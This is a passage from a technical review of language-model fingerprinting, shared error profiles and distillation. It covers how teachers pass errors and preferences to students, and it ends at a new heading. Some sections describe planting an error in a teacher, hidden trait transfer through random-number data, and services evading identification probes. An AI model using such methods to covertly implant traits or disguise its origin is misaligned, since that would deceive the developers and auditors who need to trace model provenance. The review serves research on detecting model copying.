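Models also make similar errors outside ordinary knowledge tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

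Spiro contrasts this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, a range from earlier research. The comparison is hard to interpret because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters choose probabilities at random, independently of the events and each other. If their forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will still correlate at about 0.86. The human figures are a fair benchmark only if they come from the same calculation on similar questions.

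All three models erred in the same direction, overestimating the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests overlapping training text and similar training from human feedback as possible causes, but didn't test either.

Kim and colleagues faced a similar problem when they had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés fitted a job. They defined an error as the difference from a human rating, and these errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. If the human rating was odd, every model would appear to make the same mistake.

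Correlations are lower with simple right-or-wrong scores. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.40 between different models on prediction-market questions, and 0.68 between separate runs of the same model. The second figure is therefore about the highest correlation to expect, even when two sets of answers come from the same model.

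Models may agree on real questions because they share knowledge or misinformation. To remove both, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts, such as a fictitious interaction between particles, and mark one option as correct. The same models then answered the questions in fresh sessions without seeing the marked answers.

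When a model gave an answer, it chose the marked option 54% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing. The rate rose to 86% when the writer had first invented a paragraph about the concept, although the answering model never saw the paragraph. Models tended to do better on questions from their own family, but also did well on those from other companies' models.

Some of the answers could be guessed from the wording. In the questions based on an invented paragraph, the marked option was often the longest. The researchers tried 340 of the questions and chose the marked option on 35% of the standalone questions and 55% of those based on a paragraph. The models chose it considerably more often, so they seem to rate similar answers as plausible. Two models can therefore give the same fictitious answer even if neither learned it from the other.

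### Choosing a background rate

The rate at which public models make the same mistakes varies widely between tests, from 42% on Hugging Face's questions to 60% on HELM's and 87% on the Colombian law test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. A rate can support a claim of copying only if it is higher than public models' rate on the same test.

Expected agreement also depends on the models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement for two average HELM models from different companies, and their results imply that pairs typically fall within about six or seven percentage points of the prediction. A rate of 75% would therefore be unusual for two average models but ordinary for two highly accurate ones, for which the prediction is 74%.

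An investigator can also build a separate baseline for each pair of models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models from 20 providers answer ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match. This accounts for popular wrong answers without letting the pair's own matches raise the baseline. The baseline doesn't fully account for question difficulty, because it uses each model's overall error rate to estimate how often both will be wrong.

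Tieman and Markou also tested whether models that write alike make the same mistakes. They measured similarity in writing by compressing pairs of replies to open-ended prompts, since texts that share more patterns compress better together. They adjusted for length and the mix of characters. Pairs of models with less similar writing shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. But the average correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers was only −0.22, and it weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better measures of meaning. Similar writing is a weak predictor of similar errors, so an investigator should measure the two separately.

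Any background rate of shared mistakes measured on public models includes the effects of copying that has already taken place among them. If many developers have trained on the same popular model's outputs, another model trained on those outputs will look less unusual.

If unrelated models gave the same wrong answers more often, copying would be harder to detect, even with a perfect baseline. When unrelated models give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the rate for an exact copy can be 40 percentage points higher. At the 87% seen on the Colombian law test, it can be only 13 points higher.

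## Identifying a model from its answers

Researchers test fingerprinting methods on answers from known models. They store some answers from each model as a reference, collect new ones, and count how often a method identifies the right model. Most methods tested this way rely on style or preferences, but one uses only right and wrong answers.

### Matching right and wrong answers

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked each model the items in their eight safety benchmarks once, at temperature zero, and automatic judges marked the replies. A reply passed if it did what the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. Each model's stored profile is therefore a long list of passes and fails.

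The researchers then retested 16 endpoints on 500 pre-selected items. They compared each endpoint's new passes and fails with the stored profiles and picked the model whose profile matched on the most items. This identified 13 of 14 distinct models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the identification rate runs from 66% to almost 100%.

The method couldn't separate two of the catalogue entries, probably because both names refer to the same weights. Their results differed from each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of items, which is less than the 10.0% to 10.2% on which each differed from its own earlier results.

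A 40-item test of overall ability separated 99.5% of the model pairs on at least one benchmark. In 24 of the 41 pairs it couldn't separate, both models came from the same company.

Those 41 pairs differed on a median of 1,052 items, which is compatible with equal ability. If two models each fail 12% of the items independently, one will pass where the other fails on 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 21% of items, or about 1,070 of the 5,067 that the researchers kept. Some of the differences are noise, since each model answered only once. On the benchmark where results typically changed on 25% of items between runs, a model would differ from itself on about 200 of the 817 items. The most similar pair in the collection differed on 284 items, which may not be much more than a model would differ from itself.

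Because of this noise, the test needs hundreds of items. Suppose two models differ on 21% of items, and each differs from itself on 10% between runs. On 40 items, the investigator would expect about eight differences from the wrong model and four from the right one, and chance variation of two or three either way could hide the gap. On 500 items, the expected numbers are 105 and 50, with chance variation of only seven to nine.

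### Style and crafted questions

Earlier methods used the full text of replies. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each of five chat models, and it identified which model wrote a reply with 97.1% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the replies, so the signal isn't only in the choice of words. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

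That classifier works on replies to ordinary prompts. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, instead looked for questions that reveal differences between models. They started with about 50 candidates and selected eight that worked well together. The most useful types included harmful requests, ethical questions and questions about the model itself, such as who created it. Models often answer that last question wrongly (OpenChat 3.5 claimed to be ChatGPT), but a wrong answer still helps to identify a model that gives it consistently.

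A small neural network then classified the replies. It identified 42 model versions with 95.3% accuracy using all eight questions and about 90% using only the first three. Its accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it sometimes confused with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of the same model.

Unusual questions are easy for a service to recognise. When Pasquini and colleagues simulated a service that replaced its replies to two types of question, identification accuracy fell by more than half. Switching to other types of question restored most of it. Later methods avoid recognition by asking questions that any user might ask.

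### Random numbers and one-word answers

Models are bad at choosing random numbers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for random numbers, colours, animals, coin flips and similar one-word answers. The 40 prompts covered ten tasks in four languages, and most models answered each prompt 30 times at temperature 1. When asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, and Meta's Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

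Bruckner compared the models' answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the formula below, p and q are the shares of replies in which each model gives a particular answer, and m is the average of p and q:

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Suppose models A and B both answer 42 half the time, and the rest of the time A answers 37 and B answers 47.

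| Answer | Model A (p) | Model B (q) | Average (m) | p log₂(p/m) | q log₂(q/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 37 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The divergence is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5. If 60% of the replies in a new batch from model A were 42 and 40% were 37, the batch's divergence from A's stored profile would be only 0.007. In Bruckner's data, the median divergence on a single prompt was 0.489 between different models and 0.075 between two halves of the same model's replies.

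To test whether an endpoint serves the claimed model, Bruckner averaged the divergence over the prompts and accepted the claim if the average was below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the test rejects fewer true claims but accepts more false ones. When the threshold was set so that these two error rates were equal, both were 7.3% with all 40 prompts (about 600 replies) and 10.6% with eight prompts (about 120 replies).

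At a 7.3% error rate, a customer would wrongly reject about one honest endpoint in 14. The error rate for closely related models is probably higher, because most of the false claims in the test paired models from different families. Bruckner didn't test whether the method could pick out the exact model from all 165. The method assigned models to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

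Parikh did test exact identification, using 96 questions of the "Name a sound" kind. The stored profile counts how often a model gave each answer in eight tries. The method then calculates how likely each of the 94 models would be to give the new answers, and picks the likeliest. For each new answer, a model's score is:

log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is the number of times the model gave that answer before, N is the number of times it answered the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers the models gave between them. The method adds the scores for all the new answers. The 0.1 prevents a single new answer from ruling a model out.

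Suppose V is 20 for "Name a smell", and one model answered "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) in five of its eight tries, while another never did. The estimated probability of "petrichor" is 5.1/10 = 0.51 for the first model and 0.1/10 = 0.01 for the second. One reply of "petrichor" therefore favours the first model by 51 to 1.

| Questions | Correct model, one answer each | Correct model, two answers each |
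|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

With 40 answers, about half of the errors named a model from the wrong family, but with all 96 questions, every remaining error named another model from the same family. Parikh also ran a blind test on ten models from another provider, each given a random code name. The method identified all ten using the full set of questions and eight using the best 20.

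The choice of scoring rule matters when there are few answers. On a subset of the questions, Parikh's rule identified the model from 40 answers 92% of the time, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence did so only 65% of the time. A single answer gives little information about a distribution, so in the earlier example, a single reply of "37" from model A would have a divergence of 0.31 from A's own profile.

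### A single list of numbers

In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models for 294 integers between 1 and 355, so that each reply contained many choices. They wrote the prompt in Chinese, Japanese and English, told the models not to use outside tools, and collected 5,036 lists from models with 51 labels. They trained a classifier on about 70% of the lists and tested it on 756 others.

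The classifier identified the model 92.72% of the time from one list, 96.06% from two, and 97.12% from four. Most of the signal came from summary statistics, such as how often each number appeared. Accuracy was still 91.27% without the part of the classifier that processes the numbers in order.

With one list, 18 of the 55 errors were mix-ups between models from different families. With four lists, all the errors were between models from the same family, and most involved a few pairs of versions.

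| True model | Model named | Share of tests, one list | Share of tests, four lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | 58.3% | 60.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.5% | 25.5% |

The classifier therefore fails almost completely on some versions despite its high overall accuracy. With more lists, it confused Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash more often, which suggests that the two produce very similar lists and that the classifier favours one label. It had about twice as many training lists for 3.8 Flash, but the two GLM versions had similar numbers of lists, so uneven training data can't explain every case. The samples were also small, with only 14 test lists for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

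Meng and colleagues didn't control the system prompts (hidden instructions that a service adds before the user's message), settings or interfaces used to collect the lists. The training and test lists came from the same collection, so the classifier may have learned to recognize some effects of these conditions as well as the models' habits.

### What errors and preferences contribute

None of these experiments tested errors and preferences on the same models, so their accuracy figures can't show which kind of fingerprint is better. Preferences may well need fewer questions, though, because a prompt like "Name a poet" can divide the candidates into many groups, while a right-or-wrong item can only divide them into two.

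Information theory gives a rough minimum for the number of test items needed to identify a model. Picking one model out of 94 takes about 6.6 bits. An item that half the models pass provides at most one bit, so at least seven such items are needed. An item that 95% of models pass provides only about 0.29 bits on average, so at least 23 are needed, even if every model always gives the same answer to the same item.

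Identifying a model by its preferences also requires no answer key or judge, and preferences don't disappear as models improve. However, models often share favourite answers, just as they share mistakes. In Parikh's comparison, matching only each model's favourite answers identified 76% of models from 40 answers, while the rule that also counts rarer answers identified 92%.

An error profile has the advantage of showing what a model can do. A compressed copy might still name the same favorite poets as the original but be worse at arithmetic, which only an arithmetic test would show. An investigator could therefore use preferences to identify a model and errors to check whether its abilities have changed.

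### Changes that shift a fingerprint

A system prompt can change a model's answers without changing its weights. Parikh built the profiles without a system prompt, then tested 14 models using 31 questions, each asked twice. The method identified the model 98% of the time without a system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant", and 86% with a prompt that gave the assistant a name. Asking each question four times raised accuracy with the two prompts to 94% and 91%.

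Pasquini and colleagues dealt with this by training their classifier on replies collected under many system prompts and settings, which makes it more robust. It reached 95.3% accuracy in tests with system prompts that were not in its training data. However, adding a model to the classifier takes more work than counting the model's one-word answers.

Temperature changes answer frequencies in a predictable way. When the answer is a single token, sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model answers 42 with probability 0.6 and 37 with probability 0.4 at temperature 1, those probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. A profile collected at one temperature may therefore fit poorly at another.

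Style seems less sensitive to temperature. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five temperatures had produced a reply from one Llama model. It was right only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An investigator who doesn't know a service's settings may therefore do better with longer replies.

Some models can reason at length before answering, and a service may turn this reasoning off. With reasoning off, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 gave one-word answers that Parikh's method attributed to its predecessor, Kimi K2. Separate profiles for the two settings would reduce such misattributions.

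Many services also compress models by storing their weights less precisely, which makes them cheaper to run. In Parikh's data, 13 of the 14 endpoints that declared four-bit weights were still identified as the advertised model. This is limited evidence that compressed models remain identifiable, because five of these endpoints served gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in four-bit form, and the reference profiles mixed replies from several providers. Compression can leave a detectable trace, and FLIPS, a method Parikh describes, treats a compressed model as a separate identity.

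Answers can vary by provider even when the model's name stays the same. In Bruckner's data, the median divergence over all prompts was 0.140 between two halves of one model's replies, 0.227 between two providers of the same model, and 0.463 between different models. The 7.3% error rate comes from comparing halves of replies that were collected together, so checks against a reference from another provider will be less reliable.

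Fingerprints can be stable for months if the model doesn't change. Parikh asked 14 models the same questions again after a few weeks to three months, and the models' most common answers matched their earlier ones on 89% of questions. When a single day's replies were split in half, the most common answers in the two halves matched on 84% of questions, but each half had fewer samples.

An update can change a fingerprint a lot or hardly at all. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one endpoint's results on a truthfulness benchmark differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with 2.0% expected from resampling, so the underlying model had probably changed. But Meng and colleagues' classifier could barely tell some successive versions apart, so an unchanged fingerprint can't rule out a minor update.

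Extensive further training can hide a model's family. Nvidia built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super from Llama 3.3, but in Bruckner's comparison its answers resembled those of Qwen models more than those of any Llama model.

### When the true model is missing

The methods of Parikh and of Meng and colleagues always return a model from their lists. Parikh expects the method to return the nearest relative of a model that isn't listed. Neither study tested a way to reject unknown models.

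Pasquini and colleagues added a second classifier to decide whether a set of replies was close enough to any stored model. It was right about 82% of the time. When they added a new model to the stored collection without retraining the network, the network identified that model 81.2% of the time, compared with 91% for models in its training data.

A distance threshold like Bruckner's can also reject every candidate, but it produces more false matches with more comparisons, as shared errors do. If the threshold accepts 7.3% of false claims, an unknown model compared with 165 stored models would falsely match about 12 of them on average.

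### Signatures in output probabilities

Anyone who knows the answers a model tends to give could try to train another model to give them too. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) describes a regularity that is much harder to copy, found in the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token.

Nearly all current language models calculate these probabilities in a similar way. A normalisation step near the end scales a list of internal numbers to a fixed length, which places the list on a sphere. The final layer then stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipse with many dimensions. Each point on the ellipse is a set of scores, one for each token, which the model converts into probabilities. The shape of the ellipse depends on the model's weights, so each model has its own ellipse.

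A two-dimensional example shows how the check works. Suppose one model stretches a circle of radius 1 by a factor of 3 along the x-axis and leaves the y-axis unchanged. All its outputs (x, y) then satisfy x²/9 + y² = 1. The output (1.8, 0.8) passes, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If another model stretches the circle by 2 and 1.5 instead, its outputs satisfy x²/4 + y²/2.25 = 1. The same output gives 0.81 + 0.28 = 1.09, so it can't have come from that model.

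Finlayson and colleagues tested this on four open models and an earlier saved version of one of them. Outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced them than to any other ellipse. The check even distinguished between the two versions of the same model. It needs only one generation step, while the other methods need at least one full reply.

To forge a signature without the model's weights, an attacker would have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. Determining an ellipse in d dimensions takes about d(d + 3)/2 outputs, which is five in the two-dimensional example and about 8.4 million for a model with 4,096 dimensions. At September 2025 prices, collecting enough outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo would have cost over $150,000. Calculating the ellipse from those outputs is even harder, because the time required grows with the sixth power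 of d. For a typical model with 70 billion weights, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the calculation would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they warn that this is a rough extrapolation.

Finlayson and colleagues haven't proved that no faster method exists. An attacker could also save genuine outputs and join them into a sequence that the model never produced. The researchers suggest checking whether each step fits the text before it, since the probabilities contain a lot of information about that text.

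The signature has a narrower use than the other fingerprints. It can link an output to a particular version of a model but can't show that one model descends from another, because any change to the weights that alters the ellipse breaks the match.

Checking the signature also requires much more than the text of a model's replies. The investigator needs the probabilities of thousands of tokens at a single step, and the ellipse itself. Anyone can calculate an open model's ellipse from its weights, but they can then forge the signature too. The developer of a closed model would have to share the ellipse with a trusted checker. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave any access to these probabilities, and only for a few models through workarounds.

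## Which mistakes pass from teacher to student

An error profile can reveal a model's teacher only if distillation leaves some of the teacher's mistakes in the student. Researchers can test this by choosing the teacher themselves and training a second copy of the student without it. They need the second copy because, as the surveys of public models showed, two models can share many mistakes even when neither learned from the other.

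### How closely students match their teachers

A student can be about as accurate as its teacher and still give different answers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that image-recognition students often made very different predictions from their teachers, even when the students were large enough to match them perfectly. In one experiment, the teacher and student had the same design. As the researchers added computer-generated images to the training set, the student's predictions matched the teacher's more closely, but its accuracy on new images fell. A developer who only wants an accurate student may therefore have no reason to aim for a perfect copy.

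Later work mostly agrees. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small training sets, students that gained more fidelity also gained more accuracy, but none matched the teacher completely. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made a student's replies more like its teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did. But fidelity correlated only weakly with the student's performance, so a suspect model's score is poor evidence of how much it copied.

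Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, looked separately at the teacher's right and wrong answers. They trained over 4,000 models on images, audio and text. They compared each student with two controls, a model with the same starting weights but no teacher and a model whose "teacher" gave every answer the same probability. Distillation often raised agreement with the real teacher only slightly. When the increase was substantial, it was larger on items the teacher got wrong than on those it got right.

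Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this as a safety concern, but a student that copied right and wrong answers equally would show the same pattern. Suppose a control gives the teacher's answer on 90% of the items the teacher gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. If a student copies the teacher on a random fifth of all items and otherwise behaves like the control, those figures become 92% and 52%. Agreement rises by 12 points on the wrong answers and 2 points on the right ones only because it started lower on the wrong ones. For the same reason, an investigator looking for copying will learn most from the teacher's mistakes.

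### Inherited mistakes in particle physics

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) followed mistakes from teacher to student in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*. The models had to distinguish jets (sprays of particles from a collision) that came from top quarks from background jets. The researchers distilled six teachers into five small students, and also trained each student without a teacher. The distilled students learned from both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities. To compare mistakes, the researchers set every model to accept half of the real top-quark jets, then counted the background jets it wrongly accepted.

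In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained alone. The table shows the averages over three runs for one student and the strongest teacher.

| Background jets wrongly accepted | Student trained alone | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher also accepted | 211 | 235 |
| Teacher rejected | 303 | 100 |
| Total | 514 | 335 |
| Share of mistakes in common with the teacher | 41% | 70% |

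In one pair, distillation gave the student 24 of the teacher's mistakes and removed 203 others. Across all 30 pairs, it added between 6 and 67 of the teacher's mistakes and removed between 74 and 203 others. The distilled student's errors therefore resembled the teacher's mainly because most of the student's other errors had disappeared.

Some of that resemblance could come from higher accuracy alone, since any improved student would probably stop making mistakes that a strong teacher avoids. Background jets on which two teachers disagreed give better evidence that students inherit mistakes from their particular teacher. A student was more likely to accept such a jet if its teacher had accepted it.

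The effect was modest, though. The student in the table repeated roughly two thirds of the teacher's mistakes when trained alone, and distillation raised this to about three quarters. Very small students may inherit nothing measurable. One with about 1,200 weights was no closer to its teacher's predictions with distillation than without it. The task also had only two possible answers, so it couldn't show whether a student learns which wrong answer its teacher gives.

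### Forward and reverse KL divergence

In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own replies instead of reproducing the teacher's, and the teacher scores every token using its own probabilities. Because the method requires those probabilities, a developer needs more access to the teacher than most commercial services give.

The student's training objective is usually to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It has two directions. If t and s are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to a token, then at each point in a reply:

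forward KL = Σ t log(t/s)

reverse KL = Σ s log(s/t)

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student rarely produces tokens that the teacher often produces. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability instead, so it is large in the opposite case. Both are zero only when the probabilities match exactly, so in principle training on either would eventually give the student all the teacher's errors.

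In practice, the speed can differ greatly. Suppose that at one point in a reply, the teacher makes an error with probability q and the student with probability p. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, calculate how strongly each objective pushes the student's log-odds of the error, log(p/(1 − p)), where η is the learning rate:

push under forward KL = 2η(q − p)

push under reverse KL = 2ηp(1 − p) × [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

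The push under reverse KL is multiplied by p, so it is close to zero when the student almost never makes the error. The next table shows the push for a teacher that errs 20% of the time, with η set to 1.

| Student's own error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.399 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.380 | 0.064 |
| 3% | 0.340 | 0.122 |
| 10% | 0.200 | 0.146 |

### An error planted in the teacher

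To test this, Li and colleagues planted an error in teachers from four model families, whose task was to score eight items, such as products in a shopping search, and return a list of scores. They fine-tuned each teacher on examples in which about 20% of the lists ended after the seventh item. The teachers then ended 19% to 22% of their own lists one item early, while the students did so at most once in 808 replies. The researchers then trained copies of each student with forward or reverse KL for 42 steps, using the same prompts, starting weights and learning rate.

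| Student | Teacher's error rate | Rise with forward KL (points) | Rise with reverse KL (points) | Error rate after training on the teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | 13.4 | under 0.05 | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 | 22.6% |
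| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 | 20.0% |

With forward KL, the students' error rates rose by 13 to 23 points. With reverse KL, they rose by less than 0.05 points.

The last column matters most for suspected copying from a commercial model, because an outsider can usually collect only the teacher's text. Students trained on that text made the error about as often as their teachers. These students started from an earlier version of the model and trained for 71 steps, so their results aren't directly comparable with the other columns. But when Li and colleagues trained the Qwen3 student on the teacher's text with the same starting point and 42 steps used in the other columns, its error rate still rose by 10.1 points.

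Forward and reverse KL differed in the same way for other short errors, such as repeating an item's identifier or putting the wrong number in a database query. A longer error passed to the student only in part. One teacher wrote a particular ten-token false identifier in 18.5% of its replies. After training with forward KL, the student wrote false identifiers in 12.3% of its replies, but never the teacher's. A student can therefore go wrong in the same place as its teacher but give a different wrong answer, so an investigator who counts only identical wrong answers would miss the link.

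Li and colleagues then tested whether the difference arose because reverse KL trains the student only weakly on the error itself. Training changes a model's weights according to a gradient, which sets the direction and size of each adjustment. The decision to end the list early contributed about 0.1% of the total gradient under reverse KL, compared with 5% to 14% under forward KL. The researchers enlarged the reverse-KL gradient at that one decision to its forward-KL size, without changing its direction or the rest of the training. Every run then picked up the error, which appeared in about 20% of the Qwen3 student's replies and 24% of the Llama student's.

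They also did the opposite, shrinking the forward-KL gradient at the same decision. This roughly halved the transfer to the Qwen3 student and stopped it for the Llama student. The size of the gradient at the error is therefore enough to explain the contrast. The formula is less reliable for predicting speed. It implied a 1.7-point rise in the Qwen3 student's error rate under reverse KL, but the researchers saw almost no rise.

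### Errors that arrive late or stay hidden

Reverse KL can delay an error without preventing it. When Li and colleagues extended training to 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 runs acquired the error and ended close to the teacher's rate. The other five still made it at most once in 800 replies. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 runs acquired it, but only one of 24 Llama runs did. Two students with the same teacher and training method can therefore end up with different error profiles.

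Students picked up the error much more readily if they already made it, even very rarely. Training with reverse KL raised a Qwen3 student's error rate by 11.7 points within 42 steps when the rate started at 0.11%, but by 1.0 point when it started at 0.05%. An investigator might therefore need thousands of replies to establish that an earlier version of a suspect model lacked a particular error.

An error can also spread through a related decision. One student often continued past the end of the list but never stopped early. Training with reverse KL on a teacher that stopped early corrected the overrun, but the student began to stop early too, and the error rate rose by 9.0 points. With a teacher that ended its lists correctly, the student no longer ran past the end and did not learn to stop early.

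The delay may not apply to a teacher's ordinary habits. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times as much training, students readily adopted their teacher's phrases, including some that were absent from 1,024 of the students' earlier replies. For a typical phrase that had been absent, the student closed 97% of the gap between how often it used the phrase and how often the teacher did. These phrases were usually new combinations of words the student already used, so they may have been easier to learn than the planted errors.

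A test at temperature zero may not show an error that a student has inherited. If the student has a 20% probability of stopping early, continuing is still more probable, so at temperature zero it continues. The Qwen3 student trained with forward KL produced valid lists 99.7% of the time at temperature zero, although it stopped early in 13.4% of sampled replies. The Llama and Olmo 3 students produced fewer valid lists at temperature zero, so the test can sometimes show the problem.

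An error profile collected at temperature zero could therefore miss the mistakes that would link a student to its teacher. Repeated sampling solves this. If a model makes an error 20% of the time, 14 independent replies give about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Habits of a coding agent

A student can also inherit how its teacher works through a task. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents, which are models that fix software by searching files, editing code and running tests. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, had been trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. Oderinwale used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often the agents took each type of action.

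| Agents compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Teacher and distilled student | 0.250 |
| Different generations of the same model family | 0.518 |
| Same model in two different software frameworks | 0.533 |

The teacher and student also shared their most distinctive habit, which was running a test immediately after creating a file. The teacher did this at 9.7 times the baseline rate and the student at 6.0 times.

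This evidence is suggestive and comes from a single pair. The student started as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which was not among the ten agents, so the comparison can't show how much of the likeness came from distillation. The analysis covered 284 of the teacher's attempts and 498 of the student's, so the two may have faced a different mix of tasks. Because the analysis counted actions, it also doesn't show whether the student failed the same tasks as its teacher.

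### Preferences carried by unrelated data

A teacher's traits can pass to a student even through text that doesn't express them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the researcher instructs a teacher to love cats and has it continue lists of random numbers. The researcher removes any reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tunes a student on the rest. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

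Cloud and colleagues attributed the transfer of traits to shared starting weights. If the teacher and student begin as the same model, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, which can pass on other traits too. They found no transfer between models with independently chosen starting weights. If that held generally, an inherited preference would be evidence that two models had a common origin.

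In later experiments, the effect was less predictable. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which fine-tunes a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The strength of the effect depended on the size of the add-on, and the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model that originally chose "wolf" 8.9% of the time did so 50.4% of the time after training, but only 19.9% when the test used a different system prompt from the training.

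Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights, so transfer doesn't require LoRA. Their model had 160 million weights, while Nief and colleagues' main model had about 7 billion, so both results could be correct for the models tested. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models with different starting weights, but it was much weaker. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher that had no added preference.

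| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Apart from the last row, these figures come from small models called Pythia. All the rates were well above chance, so shared starting weights strengthen the effect but aren't required. In on-policy distillation, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Those probabilities can reveal the preference directly, since the teacher may give "bear" a higher probability even where the word doesn't appear in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from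 the calculation, transfer fell sharply.

Part of the signal is in which numbers the teacher favours. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only the frequencies of the first numbers in its replies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The number habits that help identify a model can therefore also pass its preferences to a student.

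The student's preference may not exactly match the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student could also become more likely to choose colours related to the teacher's favourite.

These experiments show that developers can't reliably keep a trait out of a student by removing its visible traces from the teacher's text. They measured preferences, not mistakes on test questions, so they don't show that a whole error profile can pass through unrelated data.

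## Finding the teacher of a distilled model

Several methods are meant to identify which model's outputs a developer used to train a student. The main ones rely on likelihood (the probability the student assigns to a candidate teacher's text), on style, or on signals that the teacher's developer planted. None of these involves checking whether answers are right, so they don't use error profiles. But a test based on mistakes would face the same problems and could use some of the same solutions.

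### Why a student alone reveals little

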